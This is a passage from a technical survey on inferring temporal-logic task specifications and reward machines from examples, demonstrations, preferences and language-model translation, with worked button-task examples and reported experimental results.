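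A learner may also return a small formula so that the designer can check it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people can do this with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with time limits and numerical conditions. They showed 62 participants a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for one team's plans. Participants had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win. Their accuracy was 45% ± 20% (mean and standard deviation). Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to accept specifications, including ones that allowed the team to lose, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

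Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy, but neither the complexity of the formula nor its presentation had a significant effect. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, so the experiment did not test whether people read a five-symbol formula more reliably. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that making a formula somewhat shorter makes it usefully clearer. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

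A notation's simplicity ranking might still match what people find simple, even if they find the notation hard to read. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2023) argues that no general formal measure will match what people find simple, because that depends on the operations their minds already have. People notice that a figure is symmetric more readily than they notice that it repeats a shape, although symmetry requires the extra step of reflecting the shape. They also easily learn the pattern "same, same, different" for some material, such as syllables, but fail to learn the same pattern for nouns and verbs. On this view, a measure of felt simplicity has to start from the learner's own mental operations, which psychologists must discover by experiment. Endress's evidence concerns perception and learning, but designers may well want tasks that are hard to learn.

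### Templates built from the patterns

A more practical argument is that learners do well when they start from the patterns people use. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) restricts the candidates to formulas with three parts, modelled on patterns from Dwyer and colleagues: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and constraints on the order of subtasks. It compares three priors over the orders. The first puts all subtasks in one sequence, the second allows several independent sequences, and the third arranges subtasks in trees, where each subtask must precede those below it.

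The learner combines the prior with a rule called the size principle. If a random trace satisfies each of N clauses with probability one half, it satisfies all of them with probability 2^(−N). A demonstration that satisfies a formula with N clauses therefore gets a likelihood proportional to 2^N. After ten demonstrations, an extra clause that all of them satisfy multiplies a formula's odds by 2^10 = 1,024.

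In a simulated navigation task with five places to visit, three of them in a fixed order, the correct formula was among the top five candidates after ten or more demonstrations with both priors that allowed partial orders. Shah and colleagues also collected 71 demonstrations of people setting a dinner table. In both settings, the inferred specifications were more than 90 per cent similar to the correct ones, measured by the share of clauses they had in common.

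These results support using prior knowledge about tasks but give little reason to choose the shortest formula. The size principle favours longer formulas among those that fit, and so does part of the prior. The prior includes each possible "always" or "eventually" clause with probability 0.8, so each added clause makes a formula four times as likely before any evidence. When Shah and colleagues removed the size principle, the learner favoured simple formulas that fitted the demonstrations but ruled out little.

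The correct formulas also came from the same template as the candidates, and the learner received the relevant propositions in advance. When one prior could not express the correct order, Shah and colleagues left that prior out of the comparison. A similar bias can affect benchmarks for reward machines. Researchers often define OfficeWorld tasks by drawing a small graph with short guards, so a learner that prefers such graphs has an advantage. Its success shows that its preference matches how these researchers define tasks, but the designers who later use it may define theirs differently.

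In *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) ran a test for which nobody had written the correct formula beforehand. They simulated 24 air-combat exercises, and an expert judged whether each one met three mission objectives. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Objective | Template learner | Transformer | Failures the template learner recognised after training only on successes |
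|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.67 | 0.86 | 63% |
| Destroy the target | 0.71 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Limit friendly losses | 0.88 | 0.83 | 63% |

The first two columns of scores are for training with both successes and failures. The template learner used the prior with independent sequences. The transformer, a neural network without a template, did better on two of the three objectives. When Shah and colleagues trained it only on successes, however, it classified every exercise as a success, so the template was most useful when the examples gave the least information.

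A learned formula can classify missions well and still differ from the intended task. The third objective was to lose no more than 25 per cent of the friendly aircraft. The formula inferred from all 24 exercises had an F1 score of 0.959 on those same exercises, but it also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the enemy to lose 75 per cent of its fighters. Shah and colleagues explain that these events often accompanied success but were not part of the objective. A mission that turned back early without losses would therefore violate the formula even though it met the objective.

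The best prior also varied. In one navigation task, where all the places had to be visited in a fixed order, the tree prior gave a formula closer to the correct one after a few demonstrations, but only the prior with independent sequences recovered the correct formula exactly from a larger set. In the dinner table task, the tree prior added a rule that the fork must come before the spoon. This rule was probably a habit of the participants, and only 4 of the 71 demonstrations broke it.

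### Separating goals from mistakes

The discussion so far assumes that a designer's examples reflect the designer's goal. Without that assumption, simplicity is an even weaker guide. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who knows a person's policy π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to explain π by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if p(R) = π.

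Many pairs fit, including three that explain nothing:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants to do exactly what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what π prescribes, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A short program can take the simplest pair that fits, run its planner on its reward function to obtain π, and then build any of the three pairs above from π. In a programming language where these steps are short, each of the three is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. A pair that correctly separates someone's goals from their biases probably takes more bits, because it has to include details such as how strongly irrelevant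 numbers affect what the person would pay for chocolate and for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim informally and call it a conjecture.

They also show that reversing both parts of a pair leaves the behaviour unchanged. If a person with reward R and planner p behaves as π describes, so does a person with reward −R and a planner that does the opposite of what p would do. The second pair is only slightly more complex than the first, so we cannot use simplicity to tell what someone wants from its opposite.

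Trusted labels remove this last problem. A task's complement accepts exactly the traces that the task rejects, so one correct label rules out one of the two. If the labels can be wrong, the ambiguity returns, because any labelled sample that fits "the intended task is D, and the labels are correct" also fits "the intended task is the complement of D, and every label is reversed". The complement has a DFA of the same size, with accepting and rejecting states exchanged. Preferring the first explanation requires the assumption that the designer labels most traces correctly. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and conclude that they cannot be inferred from observations.

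Learners that tolerate errors already make assumptions of this kind. Prob-IRM's penalties treat errors as unusual, and DISS assumes that the demonstrator pursues the task with some randomness. If the demonstrator instead has a habit, such as always placing the fork first, these learners may mistake it for part of the task.

The theorem does not explain why the two button designers are hard to tell apart. They make no mistakes, and one more label would distinguish them, whereas with an unknown planner even complete knowledge of behaviour would not be enough.

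### Using the designer's own words

One designer would describe the task as "leave the lamp on", and the other as "press once to call a nurse". Language models can turn such descriptions into formulas or reward machines, which gives a learner a source of prior knowledge other than size. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses language models to translate task descriptions into reward machines, then trains agents with those machines.

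In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) give a language model the task and a description of the environment's physical constraints. The model chooses the propositions and writes the machine, and a second model labels which propositions are true in each camera image. The machine can include preconditions that the task does not mention, for example that someone must unlock a drawer before opening it. If the second model wrongly labels the drawer as open while it is still locked, the machine does not count the task as complete. A learner that minimised states would tend to remove such a precondition, because the smaller machine gives the same verdicts in episodes with correct labels. The precondition helps only if the description is right. If the drawer has no lock, the machine may reject real successes.

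Choosing propositions from the designer's description can also make rankings by size less dependent on the choice of sensors, because that description indicates which facts matter to the task.

Translation is still unreliable for complicated requirements. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 random LTL formulas, described them in English and asked language models to recover the formulas from the descriptions. With a few examples in the prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced an equivalent formula for 69 per cent of the descriptions, and GPT-5.5 did so for 67 per cent. Success fell as the formula's tree size, temporal depth or automaton size grew. Newer models may do better.

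Some of the error came from the English descriptions. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that no model had translated correctly and rewrote 29 per cent of all the paraphrases, which raised average success by about ten percentage points. Random formulas also differ from the tasks people usually want. An earlier benchmark, *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025), has the opposite limitation because it only fills in 43 templates.

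Results on practical requirements vary widely. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports five attempts by each of six models at 15 requirements. Every attempt was correct for two requirements, but only 17 per cent were correct for the hardest, which four models got wrong all five times. Checks on the form of the output catch few such failures. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86 per cent of the system's formulas were well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but only 28 per cent had the intended meaning.

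A description in words can also be ambiguous, as the English version of the coffee task was. In the 2022 study by Greenman and colleagues, some respondents read "Blue will turn on" as requiring the light to be off first, while the researchers meant only that the light would be on now or later. A translator must choose one reading, and the designer may never notice the choice.

The code-length test could also include language models. A model that writes formulas symbol by symbol gives each possible formula a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is a code length. The model would be given only the prose requirement from each entry of a specification survey and used to encode the matching task. Its total code length could then be compared with the totals for tables, guarded automata and formulas. Because the fixed notations don't use the prose, a second run without it would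 show how much of any advantage came from the designer's words. The requirements would also have to be new, because a model may have memorised a collection that has been public since the 1990s.

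## How can a learner choose without relying on one ranking?

A learner can keep several tasks that fit the sample, find a trace that some of them accept and others reject, and ask the designer to label it. The label rules out at least one task, and the learner repeats the step until the remaining tasks all accept the same traces. The designer's labels are useful because even a ranking fitted to real designers would put the wrong task first for some samples.

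### Two questions for the button tasks

The four button tasks D ("an odd number of presses"), A ("exactly one press"), B ("exactly one press in the first two steps") and C ("some press, but not on both of the first two steps") fit the designer's five labels. The learner can choose among them by asking the designer to label two more traces. The first is [∅ p p], which B and C accept and D and A reject. If the designer labels it a failure, D and A remain, and the second trace is [p p p], which D accepts and A rejects. If the designer labels it a success, B and C remain, and the second trace is [∅ ∅ p], which C accepts and B rejects.

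Two answers are therefore always enough. Starting with [p p p] would be riskier, because a success would leave only D but a failure would leave three tasks. The designer could also label [∅ p p] and [∅ ∅ p p p] together, since each of the four tasks has a different pair of verdicts on them.

The lamp's designer would call [∅ p p] a failure and [p p p] a success, which leaves only D. The call button's designer would call both failures, which leaves only A. The learner identifies the right task in each case without deciding which task is simpler, but only because its list already included both.

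### Asking about every formula up to a given size

Roy and Huang apply the same idea to millions of LTLf formulas. Their learner works as follows:

1. The designer labels a few initial traces.
2. The learner lists every formula that fits the labels, up to a limit on size and temporal depth. It starts with the smallest sizes and takes a smallest formula as its hypothesis.
3. It picks a rival formula and looks for a trace that distinguishes the two. If there is one, the designer labels it, and the learner deletes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival takes its place.
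4. If no trace distinguishes the two, they describe the same task, and the learner drops the rival without asking.
5. When no rivals remain, it adds the formulas of the next size, until it reaches the limit.

To find a distinguishing trace, the learner first checks a pool of up to 5,000 short traces. If none of them distinguishes the two formulas, it reads possible traces one step at a time. After each step, it rewrites each formula as the condition the rest of the trace must satisfy. For example, if the formulas are a U b and F b, then after a step with neither a nor b, the first becomes false and the second is still F b. Adding a step with b gives a trace that only the second accepts.

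Correct labels never remove the intended formula, and the learner stops only when every remaining formula describes the same task as its hypothesis. So if the intended formula was on the list, the final hypothesis is equivalent to it. This holds whatever the order in which the learner compares formulas. Preferring small formulas affects which questions the designer gets and how many, but not the final task.

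Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas. Twenty used three propositions, and for these the learner could ask about any trace. The other 16 came from a taxi simulation, OfficeWorld and two grids with a locked door, where the learner could ask only about traces the environment can produce. A program stood in for the designer by evaluating the target formula, and each run began with ten labelled traces. With five runs per target and four orders of comparison, the learner found the right task every time.

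The learner needed an average of 16.2 labels when any trace was allowed, 6.2 more than the initial ten, and 12.5 in the environments, 2.5 more. The 2.5 may be too low, because some environment runs used only five labels in total, which suggests that repeats among the initial traces were counted once. Larger targets needed more labels, from an average of 10.6 for formulas of size 2 to 20.9 for size 7. For the size-7 targets, the learner generated up to 5.1 million formulas. If every answer halved the candidates, 23 answers would be enough to reduce them to one. The order of comparison changed the average number of labels by at most 3 per cent.

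### Ordering candidates or excluding them

The order did matter when the learner stopped early, as soon as the three highest-ranked rivals left it with no question to ask. With the smallest rivals ranked first, it found the right task in 92 of 100 runs with free traces and 40 of 80 in the environments. Ranking the rivals closest in behaviour first reduced the free-trace result to 64 of 100, because the top three were often rewritings of the hypothesis itself.

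Hints from the designer follow the same pattern. The learner can ask the designer what kind of thing is wrong, for example whether something required is missing or events happen in the wrong order. It can use the answer to rank the candidates, or to search only the matching formulas and widen the search if none fits. The table gives the results for when the learner compared all rivals.

| Hint | Labels, free traces | Labels, environments | Right task, free traces | Right task, environments |
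|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 12.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, used to rank | 16.0 | 12.4 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct, used to restrict | 14.6 | 10.5 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, used to rank | 15.7 | 12.6 | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Incorrect, used to restrict | 13.7 | 8.8 | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

The learner used the fewest labels when incorrect hints restricted its search, because it often settled on a wrong formula early. A low label count therefore does not by itself show that the learner succeeded.

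The designer can also state a requirement, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct requirements reduced the average number of labels from 16.0 to 14.1 on the free-trace targets that had a requirement, while incorrect ones lowered the success rate to 58 of 100 runs. The simulated designer supplied these requirements as finished formulas, so the experiment does not account for mistakes in translating them from English.

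The limit on size excludes candidates too. The experiments always set it one node above the size of the target, which a real learner would not know. Raising the limit to be safe makes runs much slower. A run with a limit of nine nodes generated 31.4 million formulas, used 3.4 gigabytes of memory and took 70 seconds, compared with about 8 seconds for a limit of eight.

For most targets, the learner also considered only formulas with at most two nested temporal operators. By the theorem on repetitions, such a formula cannot distinguish three presses from four, so it cannot express "the episode lasts at least four steps", a task that needs only five DFA states.

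For the lamp, no limit is high enough, because LTLf cannot distinguish odd counts from even ones. Suppose the only candidates are A, B and C. The lamp's designer correctly labels [∅ p p] a failure, which leaves only A. The learner then stops and returns A, the call button's task. More questions of this kind cannot help, because the learner asks only about traces on which two of its candidates disagree.

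Random tests offer some protection against a wrong hypothesis. Roy and Huang's learner can finish by asking for labels on fresh random traces. If it asks for 60 labels and all of them agree with the hypothesis, the designer can be 95 per cent confident that the hypothesis misclassifies at most about 5 per cent of such traces. D and A disagree on nearly half of all ten-step traces, so a few random traces would probably reveal the mistake about the lamp.

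Random tests worked badly in the environments. Of 135 wrong formulas from the runs with the shortcut, 60 tests exposed only three, and 300 tests exposed 21. The rest misclassified at most an estimated 0.2 per cent of random episodes. Such rare errors can still matter in reinforcement learning, because a trained agent does not act at random and may find the episodes that the wrong formula rewards.

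### Can finitely many examples settle a formula?

However many examples a designer gives, a learner for full LTLf still needs a limit on the candidates, because some other task always differs from the intended one only on traces longer than any in the sample.

Restricting the operators sometimes helps. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* determines which sets of operators allow a finite set of labelled traces to rule out every other task expressible with the same operators. With at least two propositions and at least one temporal operator, a set works exactly when it lies inside one of these six, where "later" means at some strictly later step:

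- later, next, and, true
- eventually, or, true, false
- eventually, not, true, false
- eventually, later, next, true
- next, not
- later, not

None of the six contains "until", and none contains both "and" and "or". Roy and Huang's formulas use all three operators, so identifying one from a finite set of examples requires a further restriction, such as the size limit they set.

The first set works because a single positive example can limit the depth of the formula. If the intended formula has n nested temporal operators, the designer includes a trace of n + 1 steps on which every proposition is always true. Every formula from this set with depth n or less accepts the trace, and every deeper one rejects it because the trace is too short. Only finitely many other tasks remain, and the designer can rule them out with a further trace for each.

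"Eventually" and "and" together already cause trouble. Consider F(c ∧ o), "be at the coffee machine and the office at the same step", and compare it with

F(c ∧ F(o ∧ F(c ∧ F(o ∧ …)))).

The longer formula also accepts a trace that alternates between {c} and {o} for long enough. A negative example that alternates for ten steps rules out only the versions with up to ten alternating parts, so no finite set of traces rules out every version.

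A fixed ranking avoids this problem in a different way. If the learner goes through a list of all LTL formulas and returns the first one that fits, the designer needs only enough traces to rule out the earlier formulas that express a different task from the intended one. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* uses this method to show that every LTL formula has a characteristic sample for such a learner. A simplicity ranking can therefore make teaching possible even if it is unrelated to what designers want. But the designer must know the list to tell when the sample is complete, and the sample may need to be very large if the intended task comes late in the list.

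The paper also proposes labelling patterns instead of single traces. A pattern is a sequence of guards, some of which may repeat any number of times, and its label applies to every matching trace. For the coffee task, three patterns are enough:

- success: anything, then c ∧ o, then anything
- success: anything, then c, then anything, then o, then anything
- failure: any number of steps without c, then any number of steps without o

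Every trace matches either a success pattern or the failure pattern, never both, so the patterns completely determine the task in any notation. The drawback is that a designer who can write these patterns has nearly written the specification.

### Comparing two traces

Designers may find it easier to say which of two traces is better than to label each one a success or a failure. Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) combine preferences with labels in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*. They assume that a designer never prefers a failure to a success, so if the designer prefers trace x to trace y, the learner can delete every task that accepts y and rejects x.

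The lamp's designer would prefer [p p p], which leaves the lamp on, to [∅ p p], which leaves it off. This rules out B and C. The call button's designer might think three calls worse than two, which rules out D. If this designer instead considers the two traces equally bad, only A remains, because each of the other three tasks accepts one trace and rejects the other. Preferences alone can't determine the task in general, since "every trace succeeds" and "no trace succeeds" are compatible with any preferences.

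The user sets how burdensome a label is relative to a preference, and the method chooses questions accordingly. In the grid world with water and drying tiles, each label saved required about two additional preferences. Results varied more across seven standard small DFAs. The table shows three of these DFAs, with a label treated as eight times as burdensome as a preference.

| DFA | Labels only | Labels in the mixed method | Preferences in the mixed method | Total cost, labels only | Total cost, mixed |
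|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| No. 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| No. 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

The mixed method halves the query total for the fifth DFA but raises it for the other two. These totals exclude equivalence queries, which both versions needed in equal number. A program answered every query.

The algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) needs no separate labels. It fills a table with unknowns, uses preferences to establish which are equal or larger, and gets their values from counterexamples to the automata it proposes. It provably finds the smallest automaton for the teacher's task with polynomially many queries. Because the teacher confirms the final automaton, the result does not depend on assuming that designers want small automata. However, a person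 has to give that confirmation, and in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, people often approved specifications that allowed their team to lose.

### What the answers cost

Some evidence suggests that people do better with concrete cases. Prasad, Austen and colleagues built PICK, a tool that starts from several formal versions of a user's description, generates scenarios on which they differ, and has the user rate those scenarios. It works with regular expressions, temporal logic and access-control policies. In their experiments, PICK was a significant improvement over showing users the candidate expressions, and it helped reveal when none of the candidates was right.

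Prasad and colleagues also warn that answering many questions, even simple ones, tires people and leads to mistakes. If a learner deletes every formula inconsistent with a label, one wrong label can make it delete the correct formula. If a designer has a 2 per cent chance of mislabelling each trace, independently of the others, all of 16 labels are correct about 72 per cent of the time. With an error rate of 8 per cent, that falls to 26 per cent. Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would raise the 72 per cent to about 98 but triple the designer's work.

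Repetition does not help if the designer misreads a trace the same way each time. Greenman and colleagues suspect that some people who judged traces against formulas thought they could skip the first few steps. A designer who wants exactly one press in the first two steps might likewise overlook the idle steps in [∅ ∅ p] and call it a success. The learner would then return C instead of B. Shah and colleagues' method can detect answers that contradict one another, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and it then drops them and asks more questions. But it can't detect a mistake that is consistent with the designer's other answers.

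Language models could answer some questions for the designer, using a description of the task. *L∗LM* (2024) found that a model often expressed uncertainty in its reasoning and then made up a label anyway. The resulting DFAs had features that neither the examples nor the description justified. The remedy was to let the model answer "unsure". Designers should have that option too, since a forced answer about an unfamiliar episode may not reflect what they intend.

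Some traces that would distinguish two tasks cannot occur. In the taxi simulation, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" accept the same possible episodes, because the taxi cannot deliver someone it has not picked up. Roy and Huang's learner treats such tasks as equivalent, so it asks fewer questions. The choice between them matters if the environment changes. If a button jams after one press, D and A agree on every possible trace, but they differ once somebody repairs it. Asking the designer about impossible traces in advance would settle the choice, if the designer has an opinion about them.

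The recorded traces can be wrong as well as the labels. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* replaces each trace with a group of traces that differ from it in at most k truth values. A formula fits a group if it classifies at least one trace in the group correctly. Although the method considers several versions of each trace, it still returns a single smallest formula.

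The button sample shows the danger of relying on one ranking. With k = 1, the formula p, "a press on the first step", fits all five groups. It accepts [p], [p ∅] and [p p], and [p p] is one value away from the success [∅ p]. It rejects [∅] and [∅ p], and [∅ p] is one value away from the failure [p p]. A learner that minimises size would return this one-node formula to both designers. In the paper's experiment with an air conditioner, the target was "whenever the room is hot and occupied, the air conditioner is on at the next step". In three of four cases, the method returned "whenever the air conditioner is on, the room is occupied". A learner that kept several formulas could present them to the designer, who could then choose the one they meant.

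### Using disagreement between notations

The example with only A, B and C suggests that a system should run learners in several notations on the same labels. If they return different tasks, the system converts the results to DFAs, finds a trace that one DFA accepts and another rejects, and asks about that trace. A short one exists, because two different tasks whose DFAs have m and n states disagree on some trace of at most m + n − 2 steps.

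Suppose the learner that minimises states returns D for the button sample, and the formula learner returns C. They disagree on [∅ p p], and the lamp's designer labels it a failure. The formula learner must then replace C, perhaps with A, which [p p p] refutes. D agrees with every label the designer gives, while each new formula eventually disagrees with one. There are only finitely many formulas of each size, so the formulas must grow without limit while the automaton keeps its two states. This growth gives the designer reason to suspect that formulas are the wrong notation for the task, although the designer would see the same pattern for a while if the task were "an odd number of presses in the first ten steps".

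The extra notation need not require many more questions. With three propositions, there are 262,144 ways to fill in a two-state DFA. Adding all of these to 5.1 million formulas enlarges the pool by about 5 per cent, which requires less than a tenth of an extra question if each answer halves the candidates. But there are about 2.3 trillion ways to fill in a three-state DFA. Narrowing these to one would take about 41 questions at that rate, so the learner would need a limit on guards or some other way to exclude most of them.

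Agreement between notations is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the office sample, counting states and counting formula nodes both led to the same wrong task, so there would have been no disagreement to prompt a question. A careful system would therefore also ask about close rivals within each notation and test a few traces on which all its learners agree.

Parts of this procedure have precedents. In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), several generators write LTLf formulas for the same description, and the system compares the valid ones as DFAs. An earlier system by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, which Roy and Huang describe, asks users to judge behaviours that distinguish LTL candidates, but its restricted set of candidates may leave out the intended one. Both systems look for disagreement between temporal formulas. None of the studies described above uses disagreement between automata, guarded automata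 and formulas to decide when to ask a question, so the benefit of this approach over asking questions within one notation remains a conjecture.

When the designer is not available, an agent may still be able to act without choosing a task. Pressing the button on the first step and never again satisfies D, A, B and C, and would please both designers. This approach works for a short list of candidates, but in a pool of millions, almost any behaviour outside the sample will violate at least one candidate that fits the sample. The agent would then again need a ranking to decide which candidates to consider.
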